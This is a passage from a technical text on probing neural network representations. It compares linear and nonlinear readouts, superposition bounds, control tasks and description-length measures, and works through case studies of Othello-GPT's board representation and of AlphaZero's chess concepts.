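Nonlinear readouts have limits too. Shi and colleagues also consider three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, projecting the activations onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU removes the negative values, so recovery is exact. But if all three features are present with equal values, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as when none is present, so no readout can tell the two cases apart.

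### Adding a concept linearly and recovering it linearly

In both examples, the network adds each feature to its activations as a value multiplied by a fixed direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this linear representation. They distinguish it from linear accessibility, which means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers the feature's value.

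In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate the first property. They showed a vision network a picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball, and one of both. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures was close to the activations for the third. Ten further examples supported the pattern, which did not hold for the pixels themselves. This is evidence that the network adds concepts together, but it does not show that a linear readout can separate them.

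A linear readout can recover a concept even when the network stores it along a direction that overlaps with another concept's. Suppose a layer with two activations stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The activations are then (cat + happy, happy), and the readout h₁ − h₂ recovers "cat" exactly. Its weight vector, (1, −1), is at right angles to the direction for "happy", although the two storage directions are only 45° apart. A readout's weight vector can therefore point in a different direction from the one along which the network stores the concept.

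Linear recovery becomes impossible for some features when there are more of them than dimensions and they vary independently. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, a bound that Shi and colleagues derive implies

average R² over all features ≤ number of dimensions ÷ number of features

The bound is 1/2 for two features in one dimension, as in the first example. It holds for any linear readouts, however rare the features are. It limits only the average R², so a few features may still have an R² of 1 if they have their own dimensions in the layer.

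### How many dimensions recovery needs

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be to hold N concepts when at most k are active on any input. If the readout can be nonlinear, a width proportional to k log(N/k) is enough. This follows from known results in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Among the sets of concept values that reproduce the activations, the readout selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours explanations that use few concepts. Computing this readout requires the direction of every concept.

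If a fixed linear readout must recover every concept to within a set tolerance, for every allowed combination of concepts, the required width grows almost as fast as k². Garg and colleagues prove that a width proportional to k² log N is enough, and that a width proportional to (k²/log k) log(N/k) is necessary.

The required dimension grows with the square of the number of active concepts because the concepts interfere with each other. If any two concept directions overlap by at most μ, then k active concepts can disturb a readout by up to kμ. To keep this below a tolerance ε, μ has to be below ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be at least about k²/ε², multiplied by a logarithmic factor because even the pair with the largest overlap must stay within the limit.

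Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, apply these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once. They calculate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,096 activations per layer, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because they come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. The figure of 20,000 is also an extrapolation, because Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound only for tolerances above a minimum. That minimum would be about 2.2 here, more than twice the largest value a concept can take.

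The requirement to handle every combination is also very strict. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a fixed set of active concepts and random directions. The interference from different concepts then has random signs and mostly cancels, so its typical size is √(k/d) instead of k/√d. Without noise, a sufficient width is

d = (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ)

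where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With N = 1,000,000, k = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 15,000 dimensions. The construction that Garg and colleagues use for the worst case would need more than two million at the same tolerance, which is more than one dimension per concept. The constants can thus matter as much as the growth rate, and a linear readout may work on most inputs in a layer that is much too narrow to guarantee success on all of them.

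In these results, a readout succeeds if its error on each input is small, but such a readout can still have a low R². If 100 of a million concepts are active at a time, each is active in about one input in 10,000 and has a variance of about 0.0001. A readout that is typically off by 0.1 can detect such a concept with a threshold of 0.5. But its squared error, 0.01, is 100 times the variance, so its R² is about −99. Rescaling its output to minimise the squared error raises R² only to about 0.01.

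Garg and colleagues also show that adding a constant and a ReLU to each readout does not reduce the width needed in the worst case. This is consistent with the large improvement in the first example, because that improvement was an average over inputs where the two features rarely occurred together, and the ReLU failed when they did.

Readouts that look perfect in testing can also fail on rare combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that a straight boundary between inputs with and without a concept can become curved once the network has compressed many concepts into fewer dimensions. In the plane with three directions, suppose a linear classifier for feature 1 is trained only on inputs with features 1 and 2 and inputs with features 2 and 3. It separates these perfectly, but an input with features 1 and 3 falls on the boundary, so the classifier cannot detect feature 1.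 A test set containing only the familiar combinations would not reveal this failure, so test sets should hold out some combinations as well as some examples.

### Correlated features can be easier to read

The results so far mostly treat features as independent. If the two features in the first example have a correlation of ρ, the best linear readout of f₁ has

R² = (1 − ρ)/2 when h = f₁ − f₂
R² = (1 + ρ)/2 when h = f₁ + f₂

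When two features have a correlation of 0.9, a linear readout of either one has an R² of 0.05 if they are stored in opposite directions and 0.95 if they are stored in the same direction. Interference improves the readout in the second case because the presence of one feature is evidence for the other.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found this effect in networks trained on real text. The networks received a list showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, compressed it into far fewer activations, and reconstructed it. Month names, which tend to occur near the names of adjacent months, had overlapping directions arranged in a circle. A linear readout still recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

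In a network with 800 activations, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if R² was at least 0.5. By this standard, linear readouts could recover the 522 most frequent words that the network stored in superposition. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout, so a linear search through that layer would have missed most of the words it held in superposition.

A readout can also score well because a word is correlated with the words around it. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, R² was above 0.5 on ordinary passages but close to zero when the word was the only one in the input, so most of the evidence for it came from the surrounding words. A readout that benefits from such correlations is likely to fail on unusual combinations, like the confounded readouts described earlier.

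### Values arranged on a circle

Some concepts have a natural order that does not fit on a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. The paper calls such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two independent features, or into two that never occur together.

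A researcher might code the days of the week as a number n, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and try to read n from a layer with a linear map. Suppose the layer stores each day perfectly, as the point (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)) on a circle. The best linear readout of n then has an R² of only 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. The best linear readout of whether the day is Saturday has an R² of only 1/3, although a threshold on that readout would identify every Saturday correctly.

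A poor linear fit to the day number would reflect the researcher's choice of scale. The remedy is to replace the day number with the cosine and sine of the day's angle on the circle. Both are linearly decodable with an R² of 1, and together they identify the day. Engels and colleagues note that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a two-dimensional subspace, but that it does not reduce to a single direction.

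A linear readout can predict the cosine and sine with an R² of 1 even if parts of the circle have no meaning. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. They also tested whether the gaps between days represent the time of day. Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3°, about as much as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. A linear readout fitted to the seven days would output a value for every point on the circle, including points that ordinary text seems not to produce.

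### Two concepts in the sign and size of one projection

A projection is the position of the activations along one direction. Its sign and its size can encode separate concepts. For example, a projection t might take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, with its sign showing whether the reviewer liked the food and its size, 1 or 2, showing whether the review mentions a price.

A linear readout of the sign has an R² of 0.9, but for the size R² is exactly 0, because large values of t are negative as often as positive. Squaring the projection recovers the size, because t² is either 1 or 4, so (t² − 1)/3 is 0 for reviews without a price and 1 for reviews with one.

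In a real layer, the researcher does not know the direction in advance. One way to find it is to fit a quadratic readout, which uses the squares and products of the activations as well as the activations themselves:

ĉ = hᵀAh + w·h + b

Here A is a symmetric matrix of fitted weights. Its eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues are the directions along which size most affects the readout. This readout can also recover the concept "mixed review", since h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂ is 1 when the reviewer liked exactly one of the food and the service.

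Including these terms adds many weights to the readout. A layer of 768 activations has 295,296 distinct squares and products, so the fit needs a strong penalty or a great many examples. Reducing the layer to its first eight principal components leaves only 36 such terms, but the readout then misses any concept stored along the other components.

### What a better nonlinear readout proves

When a nonlinear readout does much better than a linear one on properly separated test data, the activations contain at least as much information about the concept as the nonlinear readout recovers, so the gap is due to the linear readout failing to extract information that is present. The result does not show whether the network computed the concept or the nonlinear readout did.

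A small nonlinear readout can identify mixed reviews perfectly from a layer that stores only whether the reviewer liked the food and whether they liked the service, even if the network never combines the two opinions. The readout could get the same test score from a layer that had computed the combination and stored it in the size of some projection, so the score doesn't show whether the network computed it.

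A more flexible readout could be doing more of the computation itself, so researchers need to measure how much it computes in addition to how well it predicts.

#### Control tasks

A control task for a nonlinear readout should require the same kind of computation as the concept. For the mixed reviews, we could train the same readout to identify reviews that praise the food or mention parking, but not both. If it learns this arbitrary combination just as well from the same number of examples, its success on mixed reviews is no evidence that the network represents them.

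In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of parts of speech with random word labels in ELMo, using a readout with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's basic word vectors, the readout's accuracy was 93.7% for parts of speech and 96.3% for the random labels. Accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random labels better.

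#### Description length

Voita and Titov proposed measuring the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a readout assigns probability q to the correct label, the sender can transmit that label in −log₂ q bits. Good predictions make the message short, but the receiver also needs the readout, so the total must include the bits needed to convey the readout.

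One way to include that cost is the online code. The sender divides the examples into blocks and transmits the first block without any predictions, which takes log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels. Sender and receiver then train the same readout on that block and use it to encode the second, retrain on both blocks to encode the third, and continue to the end. The description length is the total:

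L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ P(labels in block i + 1 | readout trained on blocks 1 to i)

where t₁ is the number of examples in the first block. Because every stage counts, a readout that learns from a few examples gets a shorter code than one that eventually predicts just as well but needs many.

For example, a readout predicting 1,000 yes-or-no labels might give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 for the first 100 labels and 0.95 for the rest, for a total of about 167 bits. A readout for another concept might stay at 0.5 for the first 500 labels before reaching 0.95, for a total of about 537 bits. Both end with the same accuracy, but the second concept was much harder to extract.

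The other method, the variational code, adds the cost of describing the readout's weights to the cost of the labels. It specifies each weight only as precisely as the predictions require, and it removes units that the readout does not need. Voita and Titov's results with this code were:

| ELMo layer | Parts of speech: accuracy (%) | Random labels: accuracy (%) | Parts of speech: code (thousand bits) | Random labels: code (thousand bits) |
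|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

For the word vectors, the random labels needed a code 1.6 times as long as the part-of-speech labels did, even though the readout predicted the random labels more accurately. They also needed a larger readout. After unneeded units were removed, its two hidden layers had 214 and 137 units for the random labels, compared with 33 and 49 for parts of speech. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten settings of the readout, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

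The measure is less consistent on harder comparisons. Voita and Titov also tested ELMo against a version whose layers had random weights on deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. For the second layer, the online code was shorter for the trained network (55,000 bits against 65,000), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the random one (54,300 bits against 56,800).

A short code shows that a concept is easy to extract, but the network may not have computed it. A readout can learn to combine two clean activations from few examples, so the mixed reviews would also have a short code. It is therefore still necessary to compare the concept with an arbitrary combination, using description length instead of accuracy.

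#### Usable information

Mutual information takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version that does. The researcher first chooses a family V of allowed predictors, each of which gives a probability distribution for the concept. The family must let a predictor ignore the activations if they do not help. Then

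H_V(c | h) = the smallest average of −log P(c) that any predictor in V achieves using h
H_V(c) = the smallest average that any predictor in V achieves without h
I_V(h → c) = H_V(c) − H_V(c | h)

The last quantity is the usable information that the activations provide about the concept. If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues show that if V contains linear readouts with Gaussian errors of variance 1/2, the usable information equals R² multiplied by the concept's variance, so a linear R² is a measure of usable information for that choice of V. For the praise count in our four reviews, the variance was 6.5 and the residual loss was 0.25, so the usable information is 6.25.

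Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption increases usable information without increasing mutual information, as does a layer that makes a concept easier to read.

For linear readouts with weights of limited size, Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of estimating usable information from n examples. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and depends on the lengths of the activation and concept vectors, but not directly on the number of activations. Limiting the weights has a similar effect to a ridge penalty.

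Applying the definition to a hidden concept requires at least two values of I_V, one for linear readouts and one for a larger family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. It also describes a conditional version, which measures what the activations add beyond some other variable. If that variable is a set of simple features of the input, the conditional version measures how much the layer adds beyond the raw-input baseline. The result still depends on V, and the theory does not specify which family is right for a given network.

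### Should only linearly decodable information count?

One answer is to restrict V to linear readouts, because the next layer can use the information they extract in a single step. Garg and colleagues quote an influential version of this argument from Elhage and colleagues, who studied superposition in small networks and held that the next layer could not do this with a nonlinear representation. On this view, information that needs further processing is not yet available to the network. Restricting V to linear readouts also avoids having to decide how powerful a readout may be.

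The first example shows a weakness in this argument. The best linear readout of f₁ had an R² of 0.5, but a single unit in the next layer could compute max(0, h) and recover the feature almost perfectly. The next layer applies a nonlinear function as well as a weighted sum, so a linear readout can underestimate what that layer can extract in one step.

Most networks also have more than one layer left to process the representation. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can carry out a nonlinear method of sparse recovery that improves its estimate over several steps. Transformers could therefore use features packed too densely for linear readouts, though the proof doesn't show that trained models do. Shi and colleagues add that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately. Engels and colleagues found that models use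 the weekday circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, so a search restricted to single directions would have missed part of the computation.

These cases seem to require only a small extension of the linear rule, while allowing arbitrary readouts would probably make almost every concept count as present. This suggests increasing the readout's power gradually. Adding one ReLU unit to a linear readout is enough to recover the rare feature in h = f₁ − f₂, the Saturdays on the circle, the size of the projection t and the mixed reviews. A researcher can report R² with no such units, then with one, two, four and so on, each time fitting the same readout to a control concept. A concept that becomes readable with one unit, while comparable controls need many, is a good candidate for something the network represents nonlinearly. If the concept and its controls improve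 together, the improvement probably comes from the readout rather than from how the network represents the concept.

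## Othello: a concept stated in different terms from the network's

A linear readout can also fail because the network represents a concept in different terms from the ones people use. The best-documented case is a network that plays Othello, a two-player board game whose discs are black on one side and white on the other. Play starts with four discs in the centre of an 8-by-8 board, and black moves first. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the player then flips the trapped discs. A player with no such move misses a turn. Discs can change colour many times, but an occupied square never becomes empty again.

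### Black, white or empty

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers of 512 activations, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network receives only the list of squares played so far, without the rules or any description of the board, and predicts the next square. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error was still only 0.02%, so the network cannot simply have memorised games.

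Their designed concept was whether each square is black, white or empty. A short program can compute it by replaying the moves. Because the concept is a label, not a number, they fitted classifiers. A linear classifier computes three weighted sums of the activations for each square, one per label, and chooses the label with the largest sum. Always guessing "empty" gives an error of 47%. The table shows the range of errors across the eight layers.

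| Network | Linear readout: error (%) | Nonlinear readout: error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

The linear readout's error never fell below 20%, only a few percentage points lower than for an untrained network. Li and colleagues inferred that if the network represented the board at all, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

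The nonlinear readout, a small network with one hidden layer, brought the error down to 1.7%. On the untrained network it was hardly better than the linear readout, which indicates that it was not computing the board by itself. Li and colleagues also intervened on the network by adjusting its activations in small steps until the nonlinear readout gave a different state for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors, they found an average of 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

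The network therefore held the board state and used it. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way", but their evidence showed only that one way of labelling the squares was not linearly decodable.

### Mine, yours or empty

The better labels came from looking at individual units. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes noticing units that were active on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. In both cases, the disc on D1 belonged to the player who had just moved and the disc on E2 to the player about to move.

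Nanda then fitted one linear readout to odd moves only and another to even moves only. Both were nearly perfect in the middle of the game, and their weights were nearly the negatives of each other. The network had to predict moves for both players, and the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the other player is to move. It is therefore simpler for the network to record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move than to record its colour.

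Researchers disagreed beforehand about the outcome. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear readout was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected a truly nonlinear representation.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea on the same trained network. They relabelled each square as mine, yours or empty, treating black as "mine" on odd moves and white as "mine" on even moves. They tested the readouts on 1,000 held-out games:

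| Readout | Accuracy at the best layer (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The linear readout with the new labels was slightly better than the nonlinear readout with the old ones. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same on a network they trained separately. Their best linear accuracy was 75.8% with the labels black, white or empty, and 99.5% with mine, yours or empty.

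### Why the colour is invisible to a linear fit

Consider an occupied square. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product of the two:

c = m × t

| Whose disc (m) | Who is to move (t) | Colour (c) | m + t − 1 |
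|---|---|---|---|
| Mine, +1 | Black, +1 | Black, +1 | 1 |
| Mine, +1 | White, −1 | White, −1 | −1 |
| Yours, −1 | Black, +1 | White, −1 | −1 |
| Yours, −1 | White, −1 | Black, +1 | −3 |

Suppose a layer stores m and t as separate activations that are independent and balanced, so the four rows are equally common. The covariance of c with m is the mean of m × m × t. Since m² is always 1, this is the mean of t, which is 0. The covariance of c with t is 0 for the same reason. The best least-squares fit therefore has zero weights and an R² of 0, as it did for the mixed reviews, and all the error is in the nonlinearity term.

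A linear classifier can do better than this R² suggests. The rule "black if m + t − 1 is positive, otherwise white" is right in three of the four rows, and no linear rule gets all four right. However, the usual ways of fitting a classifier would not find this rule. They minimise a loss based on the predicted probabilities, and on these four cases that loss is also smallest when both weights are zero and every prediction is 50%.

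R² depends on how often black is to move in the examples. If black is to move in all of them, then c = m and R² is 1. If black is to move in 60% of them and m is still balanced, the covariance of c with m is 0.2 and R² is 0.04. Fitting odd and even moves separately works because c = m in one group and c = −m in the other. This is also why Nanda's two readouts were nearly opposite, and why their weights cancel when the groups are pooled.

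Nanda guesses that the nonlinear readout recovered m and t from the activations and combined them in this way. That would explain why the readout succeeded, but nobody in these studies examined its internal workings to check.

### What the measured 75% consists of

The measured accuracy of 75% matches three out of four only by coincidence. It covers three labels, and a large share of it comes from empty squares. These are easy to read, because a square is empty exactly when it is outside the central four and nobody has played there. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer.

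About 46% to 53% of squares are empty, depending on the sample of positions. A readout that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right 73% to 76% of the time. The measured figure is thus about what one would expect if the linear readout could identify empty squares but carried almost no information about colour.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked this more carefully with a raw-input baseline. He summarised the moves by recording, for each square, whether anyone had played there, which player it was, and how long ago. This describes the board as it would look if discs were never flipped. He then fitted linear readouts to this summary, to the network's activations, and to both together, using separate games for fitting, choosing the layer and testing.

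| Linear readout fitted to | Black, white, empty (%) | Mine, yours, empty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of moves | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| Activations | 74.5 | 98.6 |
| Both | 76.7 | 98.9 |

Adding the activations to the summary raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the labels were mine, yours or empty, but did not help when they were black, white or empty. The linear readout of mine and yours is therefore strong evidence that the network keeps track of discs turning over, while the readout of colour is no evidence of this. The summary is also a more informative baseline than the untrained network that Nanda and colleagues used, which scored 34% to 37%, less than always guessing "empty".

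### Editing the board by adding a vector

Nanda and colleagues repeated the intervention with their linear readout. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added a multiple of the readout's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. They also tried erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction. The table gives the average number of errors in the predicted moves over 1,000 cases.

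| Change to the board | No intervention | Stepwise edit with nonlinear readout | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn over one disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase one disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This confirms that the directions affect the network's moves as expected from their labels. The stepwise edit turned discs over almost as well, so this result does not by itself show that "mine or yours" is a better description than "black or white". The argument for the new labels is that one direction per change is enough both to read the board and to edit it. Both teams also found parts of the network that use only one player's earlier moves, which is consistent with the network recording the board relative to the player.

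The board's importance varies between layers of the network. Hazineh and colleagues found that editing the board in their own network worked mainly in the middle layers. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the moves, although the readout was 99.5% accurate there. In one-layer networks, a linear readout of the board still worked well, but editing the board did not change the moves as expected.

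Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, their network often determined the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. The network may use shortcuts when few empty squares are left. Still, editing its representation of the board in late positions reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still used that representation.

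Even the successful labels may not give the most compact description. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) again reached 99% with linear readouts, which use a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and label. They then built all 192 directions from one vector per square, one vector per label and a shared rule for combining them. This readout also reached 99%, with 56,582 fitted numbers instead of 98,304. Edits based on either readout left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The separate directions may therefore reflect a more organised representation, which a researcher fitting one square at a time would not notice.

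### Is there a second copy?

A network might store the board more than once. Nanda saw signs of redundancy in Othello-GPT. The model was trained with dropout, which would encourage redundancy because backup copies help when activations are randomly removed.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested whether the network has a second linear representation of the board. They fitted a linear readout to the activations at the end of layer 5 to classify each square as mine, yours or empty. They used 50,000 games, and the readout was 99.4% accurate on 10,000 others. Only the differences between the three weight vectors affect which label scores highest, so each square's readout depends on two directions. They removed the activations' components along those two directions and fitted a new readout to what remained. It was 33% accurate, and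 they concluded that the representation is unique.

If the layer had contained a second, independent copy that a linear readout could recover, the new readout should have recovered it, so the collapse is good evidence against such a copy. There could still be a copy that only a nonlinear readout could recover, or one in another layer.

The 33% score is also puzzling. It matches random guessing among three labels, but always answering "empty" should be right about half the time. The score may weight each label equally, which would give a constant guess 33%, or the second fit may have gone wrong. Repeating the test and reporting the accuracy for each label would show which explanation is right.

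### Restating a concept after a failed fit

It helps to try other formulations of a designed concept before concluding much from a large residual. A good place to start is with changes that don't affect the network's task. In Othello, swapping the colours of the discs and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, which suggests describing each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. Similarly, a score defined from white's point of view may be easier to read out if it is defined from the point of view of the player about to move.

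A simple check is to split the examples by a context variable, such as whose turn it is, and fit a readout to each group. If both readouts work but have opposite weights, the network probably stores the concept multiplied by that variable. The researcher can then fit the product directly. For a numerical concept c and a context variable t that is always +1 or −1, a readout p of the product has the squared error

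(c × t − p)² = (c − t × p)²

because t² is 1. Anyone who knows t can therefore turn the readout of the product back into a prediction of the original concept with exactly the same residual loss.

The context variable needs a careful definition too. Nanda and colleagues used odd and even moves, but a missed turn breaks the link between the move number and the player, as *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) explains. The network's input does not mark missed turns. Garg found that the network predicted a legal move in 99.94% of all positions but in 98.67% of those after a missed turn. Cao and colleagues found that linear readouts could also separate two other concepts that depend on whose turn it is: legal moves, and moves that would be legal only if it were the other player's turn.

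Other restatements change a concept's scale. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a unit equal to the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that the choice depends on the observer. This freedom needs a limit, because a researcher could always define the "concept" as whatever a weighted sum of the activations computes. A reasonable rule is that people must be able to calculate the restated concept from the input without looking at the activations. "Mine or yours" meets this rule because it requires only the board and whose turn it is.

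Every formulation is another chance to succeed by luck. Suppose a researcher tries four versions of a concept, each on its own and multiplied by each of four context variables. That makes 20 attempts. If none of the versions is really readable and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the test anyway, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Requiring each version to pass at the 0.25% level would bring this back to about 5%. Alternatively, one can choose the formulation on validation data, as with the choice of layer. Garg recommends stating the target and the baseline before looking at any scores. The baseline must be refitted for each formulation, since the same summary of moves predicted "mine or yours" better than "black or white".

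Luck cannot explain the Othello result, because the improvement was about 25 percentage points and appeared again in a separately trained network. A researcher whose twentieth formulation raises R² from 0.30 to 0.35 has much weaker evidence, and readers can judge it only if the researcher also reports the other 19.

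## Chess: reading Stockfish's evaluation terms from AlphaZero

Many chess concepts are matters of judgement, unlike the contents of an Othello square (empty, black or white), which a readout gets either right or wrong. Strong players can disagree about how safe a king is because they weigh weak squares near it and missing pawns differently. A large residual may therefore reflect a difference between the network's evaluation and that of the people who defined the concept.

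*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* is the main study of such concepts. Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, posted it in 2021 and published a revised version in 2022.

### A network that never saw a human game

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network receives a position, the positions that led up to it and details such as castling rights. It gives each possible move a probability and predicts the result of the game. The search runs the network on many possible continuations before choosing a move. The network started with random weights and trained only on games that AlphaZero played against itself. It learned to predict which moves the search would favour and who would win.

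AlphaZero had no human source for concepts such as king safety, and nothing in its training rewarded it for evaluating positions as people do. If such a concept becomes readable from the network during training, the network did not copy it from people, whereas a language model trained on chess books could have picked it up from them.

Chess also comes with a large supply of designed concepts, because programmers spent decades writing functions that score positions. McGrath and colleagues took theirs from Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine whose evaluation was still entirely hand-crafted. The engine adds up separate terms to get a total score. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, describe these terms for a later version, Stockfish 14.1. Six of the main ones are:

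| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | The value of the pieces, by type and location |
| Imbalance | Particular combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops |
| Mobility | The number of safe squares that pieces can move to |
| Space | The number of secure squares in the centre |
| Threats | Attacks on the opponent's weak points |
| King safety | Weak squares and pawn cover near the king, and the pieces that could attack it |

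McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, many of which are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the playing side has two bishops, is in check or could capture the opponent's queen. Others are counts, such as the difference in the number of pawns. They defined these examples relative to the playing side, not White, which avoids the problem that made the disc colours hard to read out in Othello.

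### From positions to readouts

The AlphaZero network has 20 blocks of layers. Each block computes a correction and adds it to the activations it receives:

h at block d + 1 = h at block d + correction computed from h at block d

McGrath and colleagues treat each block as one layer, whose output has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all. They fitted a separate readout for every concept at every layer, and repeated this for networks saved at different points in a training run of one million steps. This gives a grid of scores for each concept. They call the grid a what–when–where plot because it shows which concept becomes readable, when in training, and at what depth.

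The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. McGrath and colleagues computed the concepts and activations for every position and removed duplicates. For numerical concepts, they then drew 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. They balanced the yes-or-no concepts so that half the examples were positive, which left 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept.

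The readouts used a lasso penalty, with its strength chosen by cross-validation. For numerical concepts the score is the test R². For yes-or-no concepts it is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0:

score = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 90% therefore scores 0.8. R² computed from the same yes-or-no predictions would be only 0.6, so a score of 0.8 for check and an R² of 0.8 for mobility are not equivalent.

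#### Positions from the same game

McGrath and colleagues sampled positions individually, so one game could supply both training and test examples. They drew 100,000 training positions from 100,000 games, an average of one per game. If the games were of equal length, about 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, of the test positions would have come from a game that also supplied a training position.

Most of these pairs were not close neighbours. If a typical game has 80 positions, only about one test position in 40 had a training position directly before or after it. The leak is much weaker than in the brain recordings described earlier, where training included many segments from each person and all of a person's segments had the same label. The leak would matter most for features that persist through a game, such as pawn structure.

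The overlap probably inflates some scores slightly, but it is unlikely to explain the main results, because readouts from the input had the same overlap and still scored low on many concepts. Splitting the data by game would have removed the doubt with little extra work.

### Baselines for the readouts

Each plot includes two of the baselines described earlier. Layer 0 is the raw input, and training step 0 is the untrained network. Both baselines scored low for many concepts, so training must have made these concepts easier to read.

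For simple counts, such as the difference in the number of pawns, the input baseline should already be high, as it was for the praise count.

McGrath and colleagues also fitted readouts to random labels, and these readouts scored zero at every layer and training step. An unpenalised fit with 16,384 activations and 100,000 examples would have an expected test R² of about −0.20 on pure noise, as calculated earlier. The score of zero therefore suggests that the penalty suppressed nearly all the weights.

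Random labels are a weak control, however, because no rule connects them to the board. A stronger control for the threats term would keep its structure but replace its bonuses with random ones, so that a pawn attacking a rook might score less than a rook attacking a pawn. If AlphaZero's activations predicted this invented score as well as they predicted Stockfish's, that would show that attacks are readable from the activations, but not that the activations reflect Stockfish's way of valuing them.

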